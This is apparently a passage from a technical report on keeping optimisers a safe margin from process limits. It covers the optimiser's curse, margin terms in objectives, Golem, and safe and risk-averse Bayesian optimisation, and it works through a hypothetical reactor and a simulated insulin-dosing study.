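Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three projects are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value are unbiased with independent errors, the highest estimate will usually be too high. On average it exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations, so whoever chooses that project should expect to be disappointed.

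The same happens with limits. Suppose engineers compare ten recipes for the reactor, each with its own feed and coolant flow. A model predicts each recipe's peak temperature, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 °C. All ten actually peak at 175 °C, but the engineers do not know this. The optimiser picks the recipe with the lowest predicted peak because it seems to leave the most room for extra heating.

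The lowest of ten predictions is too low by an average of 4.6 degrees, so the model predicts a peak of about 170.4 °C when the real peak is 175 °C. If the optimiser adds heat until the predicted peak reaches 180 °C, the real peak will be about 184.6 °C. A back-off of 7 degrees lowers the real peak to 177.6 °C on average, but the chosen recipe then has a nearly 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, instead of 1 per cent.

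| Recipes compared | Average error at the chosen recipe | Chance of exceeding 180 °C with a 7-degree back-off | Back-off needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 °C | 1% | 7.0 °C |
| 3 | 2.5 °C | 3% | 8.1 °C |
| 10 | 4.6 °C | 10% | 9.3 °C |
| 30 | 6.1 °C | 26% | 10.2 °C |

This kind of violation is also worse than one caused by a temporary control error, because a recipe whose real peak is 183 °C will exceed the limit every time the operators use it.

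The table exaggerates the effect for most real searches. It assumes that the recipes are equally good, but the effect weakens when one is clearly better than the rest. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment among three options falls from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05.) Neighbouring settings also tend to share the same model error, so a search over a thousand nearly identical temperatures involves fewer than a thousand independent errors.

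*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) added errors to the estimates used in a chance constraint and checked whether the selected strategy actually satisfied it. Random errors of up to 30 per cent caused no violations. Consistent underestimates were more harmful. The violation rate was 0.7 per cent when estimates were 30 per cent too low and 33 per cent when they were 50 per cent too low. The rule chose among separate strategies, so a small random error may rarely have made a forbidden one look acceptable. A search that deliberately works at a limit probably has less protection, because many of its candidates are only just inside or outside the limit.

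When a candidate just outside the limit passes the test, that is evidence of a large error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that keep a change when it appears to help, includes a calculation that applies directly here. If a recipe would really exceed the limit by 3 °C and the model's error has a standard deviation of 3 °C, the recipe passes only when the model underestimates its temperature by at least 3 °C. Among such recipes that pass, the average underestimate is 4.6 °C.

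Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian statistics before choosing a setting. If experience shows that recipes typically peak at 175 °C, and the true peaks vary as much as the model's errors, the engineers should halve any predicted difference from 175 °C, so a prediction of 170 °C becomes 172.5 °C. The surrogate models in Bayesian optimisation already make this kind of adjustment, and if their assumptions about the process were exactly right, the prediction for the chosen setting would be unbiased.

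The adjustment can backfire for unusual settings. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a model can be accurate on average over past data but badly wrong for rare cases, because fitting methods that prevent wild predictions also pull predictions for rare cases towards the typical value. An optimiser can then choose a rare setting that is much hotter than the model predicts. A fresh measurement at the chosen setting avoids this problem, because its error did not influence the choice of setting. The engineers would have to make that measurement with extra back-off and raise the temperature only afterwards.

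### The optimum at the tightened limit

After the engineers lower the limit from 180 to 173 °C, the optimiser treats the new limit as it did the old one. The constraint T ≤ 173 is active and its multiplier is still 2 units an hour. A setpoint of 165 °C would have about twice the margin to the real limit, but the objective counts only the loss of 16 units.

The managers can also relax the tightened limit without changing the real one. Raising the permitted share of violations from 1 to 5 per cent would earn 4 units an hour. Estimating the standard deviation as 2.5 °C instead of 3, perhaps from a quiet month, would earn about 2. Neither change looks like raising a safety limit, and running at 174 or 175 °C breaks nothing at first, so success can gradually lead managers to reduce the back-off, as it led NASA to relax its standard for O-rings. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits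 Analysis Tips* calls the margin that operators add after an incident, or because they don't know the process well, "a neglected opportunity". Some of that margin may well be unnecessary, but an incident is also evidence that the earlier calculation left something out.

A fixed back-off also stays the same when the cost of extra margin changes. With the temperature limit at 173 °C and the cooling limit unchanged, the reactor with two settings runs best at a feed of 33.5 litres a minute and earns 446.5 units an hour. Lowering the temperature by another ten degrees would allow more feed, so it would reduce income by only 5 units an hour, or about 1 per cent. Most operators would probably accept that loss for the extra margin, but the optimiser will stay at 173 °C.

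## Objective terms that reward distance from a limit

Unlike a fixed back-off, a margin term gives margin a value in the objective, so the optimiser can keep more margin where it reduces performance only slightly and less where it reduces performance a lot. The result depends heavily on the shape of the term, and the simplest shape fails on the 180 °C reactor.

### Why a fixed reward per degree fails

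Let s be the margin in degrees. The reactor then runs at 180 − s and earns 360 − 2s units an hour. If the engineers add a reward of w units for each degree of margin, the objective becomes

360 − 2s + ws = 360 + (w − 2)s

With w = 1.9, the score falls as margin grows, so the best margin is zero. With w = 2.1, the score rises with margin, so the best temperature is the lowest the equipment allows, 100 °C, where the reactor earns only 200 units an hour. With w = 2, every temperature scores 360. No value of w makes 10 °C the single best margin.

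A fixed reward per unit of distance from the limit changes the slope of the objective, but the objective is still a straight line, so it is highest at one of its ends.

The same reward can work if income curves. The reactor whose income peaks at exactly 180 °C has an income of 360 − 0.02s² at a margin of s degrees. Each degree of margin reduces income by more than the one before, and a reward of 0.4 units a degree gives a margin of 10 °C. But in many processes income rises steeply and in a nearly straight line towards the limit, so the reward itself usually has to curve. The first few degrees of margin must be worth more than 2 units each, and later ones less.

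### Four ways to get a moderate margin

A logarithm has this shape. The objective 360 − 2s + 14 ln(s) is highest where another degree adds as much to the logarithmic term as it takes from income:

14/s = 2, so s = 7.

As s approaches zero, the logarithm falls without bound, so the optimiser never chooses the limit itself. The weight equals the hourly income the operators give up for margin. Here they give up 7 degrees at 2 units each, which is 14 units an hour. This holds for any weight and any price per degree, as long as income rises linearly with temperature. Whoever sets the weight therefore needs to know how much hourly income they would give up for margin.

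The engineers could instead set a target margin, say 10 °C, and penalise shortfalls. With a penalty of 0.5(10 − s)² on margins below 10 °C, one more degree reduces the penalty by about 10 − s units. The optimum is where this equals the 2 units of income lost per degree, at s = 8. The optimum is always below the target, because the penalty is almost flat near 10 °C while each degree of margin given up still adds 2 units of income. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 5 gives a margin of 9.8 °C. Lowering it to 0.1 gives zero, so a penalty can be too weak to keep any margin. The user has to choose both the target and how heavily to penalise a shortfall.

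An expected failure cost is easier to justify. Suppose the true temperature varies around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and each hour above 180 °C costs 1,000 units in damage. The objective is

360 − 2s − 1,000 × P(T > 180)

Running one degree hotter gains 2 units and raises the probability of exceeding the limit by φ(s/3)/3, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The two effects balance when φ(s/3) = 0.006, or when s is about 8.7. The reactor then spends about 0.2 per cent of its time above the limit. The trip formula at CEBAF similarly converts closeness to a limit into an expected number of failures.

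The user needs to know the cost of a failure and the size of the error, and the size of the error matters more. Raising the damage cost tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000 units, increases the best margin only to 10.8 °C, while doubling the standard deviation from 3 to 6 °C increases it to 15.9 °C. The engineers should also keep the original limit as a constraint on the setpoint. Without it, if they price the damage below about 50 units an hour, the best setting is 200 °C, where the reactor is always above the limit and always incurs the damage cost.

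The last option avoids weights. The engineers decide that 95 per cent of the best income is enough and choose the largest margin that still delivers it. The best income is 360, so income must be at least 342, and 360 − 2s = 342 gives a margin of 9 °C. The engineers need to know the best income, which may not have been measured if nobody has run the reactor at 180 °C. They must also decide whether to measure output as, for example, income or profit. If the plant has fixed costs of 260 units an hour, its best profit is 100, and keeping 95 per cent of that leaves a margin of only 2.5 °C.

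The table also shows what happens if the price of the product doubles, so that each degree earns 4 units.

| What the optimiser maximises | Margin | Income, units an hour | Margin if the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| income + 1 unit per degree | 0 °C | 360 | 0 °C |
| income + 3 units per degree | 80 °C | 200 | 0 °C |
| income + 14 ln(s) | 7 °C | 346 | 3.5 °C |
| income − 0.5(10 − s)², below 10 °C | 8 °C | 344 | 6 °C |
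| income − expected failure cost | 8.7 °C | 343 | 7.9 °C |
| margin, with at least 95% of the best income | 9 °C | 342 | 9 °C |

The four workable terms give similar margins because I chose their weights to do so for this reactor. But when the product's price doubles, the logarithm halves the margin, while the 95 per cent rule leaves it unchanged. The expected failure cost barely changes it, which seems right, since the danger of a hot reactor has little to do with the price of its product.

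### Golem: scoring a setting by its average result

In a laboratory, the settings themselves may be imprecise. A dispenser asked for 5 millilitres may deliver 5.1. Aldeghi, Häse and colleagues (2021), in *Golem*, present a method that scores each setting by the average result over the errors likely to occur there:

g(x) = average of f(x + δ)

Here f is the result at the true setting and δ is the random error, whose distribution the user supplies. An ordinary search then looks for the setting with the best g.

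Golem fits a regression tree to the results so far. The tree divides the range of settings into blocks and predicts a single value for each. The average for a setpoint is the sum of each block's value times the probability of landing in that block. Suppose a tree for the reactor predicts 330 units below 170 °C, 350 between 170 and 180 °C, and zero above 180 °C because the interlock stops production. With an error of 3 °C and a setpoint of 175 °C, the temperature falls in the middle block 90 per cent of the time and in each of the others about 5 per cent, for an average of 332 units. At a setpoint of 179 °C, the temperature exceeds the limit 37 per cent of the time, and the average drops to 221.

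The margin here comes entirely from the fall in income above 180 °C. If the reactor kept earning 2 units for each degree beyond the limit, upward temperature errors would add as much income on average as downward errors removed. The average income at a setpoint T would be 2T, and the best permitted setpoint would still be 180 °C. If crossing the limit stops all income, the best setpoint is about 172.4 °C, a margin of 7.6 °C. Averaging over errors therefore keeps the setpoint below a safety limit only if the objective includes the consequences of crossing it.

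The model used in the search must also include the drop in the objective above 180 °C. A regression tree fitted only to data from below 180 °C extends the constant prediction of its highest block upwards, so it predicts that 183 °C is as good as 179 °C. Aldeghi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are least accurate near the edges of the search range, and suggest collecting data over a wider range than the one allowed for the final setting. For a safety limit, that would mean running the reactor too hot. The engineers would do better to add an assumed loss above 180 °C to the model by hand, which amounts to including an expected failure cost.

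### Golem's tests on an analytical instrument

Aldeghi and colleagues applied the method to high-performance liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a liquid sample. Six settings control how a robot draws the sample and sends it through the instrument. The goal is a large peak area, which means much of the sample reaches the detector.

They first analysed 1,386 past experiments. Errors in the volume of one tube did the most harm, lowering the average peak area from over 2,000 to about 1,500 when their standard deviation was 10 per cent of the volume's range. The best volume still stayed near 0.3 millilitres, so changing the setting could not help much, and the laboratory would have to control the volume more precisely. The best volume for the sample loop rose with the error, from about 0.04 millilitres at 10 per cent to 0.06 at 20 per cent and 0.08 at 30 per cent. A user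 who underestimates the error will therefore keep too little margin, while overestimating it gives up peak area needlessly.

They then ran searches from scratch on a simulated instrument, with errors in both volumes. The goal was to find the settings with the least variation among those with an average peak area above 1,000. Like the 95 per cent rule, this sets an acceptable output first and then favours reliability. On average, the searches appeared to reach the target in fewer than 50 experiments, but in 10 of 50 runs (20 per cent), the true average at the chosen setting was below 1,000. Two other search algorithms missed the target in 24 and 34 per cent of runs.

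Optimistic estimates probably caused many of these misses, as in the optimiser's curse. When Aldeghi and colleagues required the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval to exceed 1,000, all 50 runs met the target. The task was much harder with errors in all six settings. After 200 experiments, the three algorithms had found a valid setting in 78, 70 and 42 per cent of runs.

Many individual results can be poor even when the average meets the target. The smallest achievable standard deviation at the target was about 300, so if the results were spread symmetrically around an average just above 1,000, nearly half would fall below 1,000.

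### Interior-point methods: a logarithm of the cautious margin

The logarithmic term comes from interior-point methods, a standard family of optimisation algorithms that approach a limit from inside. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, adapted it to experiments. Each next trial is the setting that minimises

α(x) − τ Σ ln[mᵢ(x) − bσᵢ(x)]

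α(x) is any ordinary acquisition function, written so that lower is better. For each limit i, mᵢ is the predicted margin, σᵢ its uncertainty and b the confidence factor. The logarithm is undefined at zero and below, so the search can try only settings where even the cautious estimate of every margin is positive.

The best margin is larger when the predicted margin is less certain. If the reactor's predicted margin has a standard deviation of 3 °C and b is 1, the term becomes 14 ln(s − 3) and the best margin s is 10 °C. Once more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 °C, the best margin falls to 7.5 °C.

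Ordinary interior-point methods shrink the weight τ towards zero during the search, because users want the final answer to be the true optimum. On the reactor, weights of 14, 7 and 3.5 give margins of 7, 3.5 and 1.75 °C. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also allow a constant weight, which a user needs to keep a margin in the final setting. That weight must be large enough, because a constant weight of 0.1 would keep the reactor only 0.05 °C below the cautious estimate of its limit.

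They tested the method, with a weight of 0.1, on insulin doses for ten simulated adults with type 1 diabetes. Each patient ate identical meals containing 80 grams of carbohydrate. The search started at 0.5 units of insulin and could go up to 20. After each meal, it used six hours of glucose readings to calculate the lowest glucose level and a penalty for poor control. The safety limit was 70 milligrams per decilitre, because lower levels can be fatal.

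The search found the best dose for each of the ten patients within five meals. For the first patient, it was about 6 units. Some noisy sensor readings fell below 70, but the true glucose levels never did. The common method of multiplying the acquisition function by the probability of feasibility tried doses that would have killed a real patient. An older barrier method, which takes the logarithm of the predicted margin without subtracting the uncertainty, caused severe low glucose at the second meal. SafeOpt did about as well as the new method.

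The formal guarantee depends on the same confidence factor that Fiedler and colleagues criticised in SafeOpt, so a real patient would also need other protection. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) proposes similar searches for long-acting insulin and for radiotherapy, where the dose must kill a tumour without harming healthy tissue.

### Penalising noise

Some settings give steadier results than others. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, maximise

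f(x) − αρ²(x)

where f is the average result, ρ² is the variance of the noise and the user chooses α. The search measures each setting several times and fits one surrogate model to the averages and another to the variances. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) reduces the cost of this by choosing the number of repeats according to how uncertain the estimates are.

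Makarova and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of SwissFEL, the X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute, using a neural network trained on real measurements. They tuned the laser's four most sensitive settings over 200 rounds and repeated the experiment 15 times. The method chose settings with much lower variance and only slightly lower pulse energy than those chosen by ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

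Penalizing the variance of income can keep a process away from a limit only if the process becomes less steady as it approaches that limit. If the reactor's temperature varies by 3 °C at every setpoint, the variance of its income is the same everywhere, so the penalty doesn't change the best setpoint. If the standard deviation of income is instead T − 150 above 150 °C, and α is 0.05, the objective is 2T − 0.05(T − 150)². This is the same formula as for the reactor with catalyst wear, so the best temperature is again 170 °C.

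### Searching for the largest margin with acceptable output

*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published method to the 95 per cent rule. The user chooses the lowest acceptable result, t, and the method looks for the setting with the largest radius r within which every setting gives at least t and lies inside the search range. It needs no estimate of the errors that will occur later. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that methods based on averages cannot guarantee an acceptable result at every setting within the range of error.

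On the reactor, with t = 342 and a search range that ends at 180 °C, every temperature from 171 to 180 °C is acceptable. The method selects the middle, 175.5 °C, which leaves 4.5 degrees on either side. The 95 per cent rule selected 171 °C because it accounts only for the margin to the safety limit, but any downward error from there would push income below 342. The middle is better if a shortfall in income matters as much as overheating, but for most reactors overheating matters more.

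The search range has to end at the safety limit. If it extended to the equipment's maximum of 200 °C and income kept rising, the middle of the acceptable range would be 185.5 °C.

Kinnunen and colleagues tested the method on four artificial functions and a simulated robot that pushes objects, each with a low and a high threshold. After 20 trials per setting, averaged over 30 random starts, the search found the full achievable radius, to two decimal places, in six of the ten cases. An earlier robust method did slightly better in three cases, but it was given the right error size beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation did worse than the search in all ten. In a test with six settings, however, ordinary Bayesian optimisation was more efficient when the threshold was close to the maximum, because the few acceptable settings were then all near the peak.

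The new method runs most of its trials around the edge of the acceptable region, and often none near the setting it recommends. This is efficient if a bad trial only produces a poor material. Near a physical limit, the method has the same problem as BE-CBO, and the laboratory would have to combine it with a safe search.

### Self-driving laboratories

Automated laboratories could use such methods now. *Data-driven optimization* (2026) states that these laboratories choose experiments almost exclusively by Bayesian optimisation, and *Atlas* (2025), a software package built for them, offers robust, constrained and multi-objective searches. Its developers demonstrated it by optimising the oxidation potential of metal complexes on an automated electrochemical platform. The evidence for margin terms comes mainly from simulations, because laboratory runs in which such a term determined the final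 setting are hard to find.

The way laboratories compare algorithms may also discourage margin. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* proposes the rate of constraint violations as a measure of safety. This measure is useful, but it gives the same score to an algorithm that finishes every run 0.1 °C below a limit and one that finishes 10 °C below it.

### Several limits at once

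Most processes have more than one limit, and the engineers then have to compare different kinds of margin. Take the reactor with two settings, temperature and feed, which earns 450 units an hour at its best corner. Let s be the temperature margin and c the margin in the cooling limit, T + 2F ≤ 240. As long as the pump has capacity to spare, income is

450 − 0.5s − 1.5c

Suppose the managers are willing to give up 2 per cent of the income, or 9 units an hour. The size of each margin they get in return depends on how the objective combines the margins.

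| What the optimiser maximises | Temperature | Feed, litres a minute | Temperature margin | Cooling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s + c | 162 °C | 39 | 18 | 0 |
| the smaller of s and c | 175.5 °C | 30 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| ln(s) + ln(c) | 171 °C | 33 | 9 | 3 |

Maximizing the sum of the margins widens only the margin that is easier to widen and leaves the cooling system at its limit. Maximizing the smaller margin makes the two margins equal. Maximizing the sum of their logarithms divides the 9 units equally between them, so the margin that is easier to widen ends up three times as large as the cooling system's.

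To use the smaller margin, the objective must measure both margins on a common scale. Engineers often express margin as a share of the limit, which worked for the loss monitors at HIPA because a reading of zero meant no loss. This works badly for temperature because the share depends on the units. Nine degrees is 5 per cent of a 180 °C limit, but 2 per cent of the same limit written as 453 kelvins. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of the limited quantity removes the dependence on units. If the cooling load varies twice as much as the temperature, equal protection for 9 units an hour means margins of about 2.6 for temperature and 5.1 for cooling. The sum of logarithms gives the same answer on any scale, since rescaling a margin only adds a constant, but this also means that it does not account for which quantity varies more.

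The smaller of two margins also has a kink at the settings where a different margin becomes the smaller one, like the merged loss signal at HIPA. A laboratory should therefore model each margin separately and take the smallest prediction.

Another approach is to calculate the Pareto front between income and margin and let a person choose from it. Roussel and colleagues write that accelerator operators can select one point on such a front to suit their preferences, or keep the whole front as a set of operating modes for different purposes.

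With one setting, the reactor's front is a straight line on which each degree of margin loses 2 units an hour, so it gives little guidance. With two settings and the cooling limit held active, the front bends at 160 °C. Lowering the temperature from 180 to 160 °C loses only 10 units an hour, because the pump can deliver more feed. The pump reaches its maximum at 160 °C, and the next 20 degrees lose 40 units an hour. Someone looking at this front would probably choose 160 °C, perhaps with a little less feed to give the cooling system some margin too. An optimiser with a badly chosen weight could easily miss this point.

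### Objections to margin terms

The weights are arguably arbitrary. Makarova and colleagues set α to 0.5 and 1 for the laser, but to 20 and 100 when they tuned a program that detects credit card fraud. Much of such a difference can come from units. A user who multiplies every result by ten must divide α by ten to keep the same trade-off.

Leaving out the margin term is still a choice of weight, because it gives every degree below the limit a value of zero. It is better to express the weight in terms people can judge, such as 14 units of income an hour or 1,000 units of damage for each hour above the limit. This works for broken equipment but much less well for injuries, because people will not agree on their price. For injuries, a strict limit should come first, and the margin term should only add to it.

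Margin also reduces output. The four workable terms lower income by 14 to 18 units an hour, or 4 to 5 per cent. If an hour above the limit really does 1,000 units of damage and the temperature varies by 3 °C, the reactor nets about 336 units an hour after damage with a margin of 7 °C, and 340 or 341 with the settings from the other three terms. At 180 °C, it loses 140 units an hour. Having a reasonable margin therefore matters far more than choosing the perfect term. But if the limit is already so cautious that crossing it does little harm, most of the lost output brings no benefit.

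A harder problem is that a margin term rewards distance only from limits that somebody measures or models. It can even reduce the margin to other limits, as the cautious tokamak controller did with its beam power. In the two-setting reactor, increasing the temperature margin raised the feed from 30 litres a minute to as much as 39. If unreacted feed builds up in a cooler reactor and nobody tracks it, the term increases the temperature margin but makes a cooling failure more dangerous.

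Estimates can partly make up for missing measurements of a safety constraint. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) covers problems where the constraint's true value is never observed and the search must allow for errors in its estimate. Someone must still know that the constraint exists. For hazards nobody has thought of, limiting how far the search moves from settings with a long record of safe use may help more than any margin term.

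Finally, managers can lower a weight as easily as they can raise a limit. Halving the logarithm's weight from 14 to 7 earns 7 more units an hour and reduces the margin from 7 to 3.5 °C. With a temperature error of 3 °C, the share of time above the limit rises from 1 to 12 per cent, yet the records would show only a change to a tuning parameter. Doubling the product's price reduces the margin by the same amount, even if the weight stays at 14.

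If the original limit stays as a separate constraint, lowering the weight on margin can use up only the margin below that limit. An expected failure cost adds some protection, because managers who want to lower it have to argue that failures now cost less or that the temperature is steadier, and engineers can check both claims. With any of the terms, the plant can require people who propose a change to report the margin it would leave, so that reviewers see a margin of 3.5 °C instead of 7 °C as well as the new weight.
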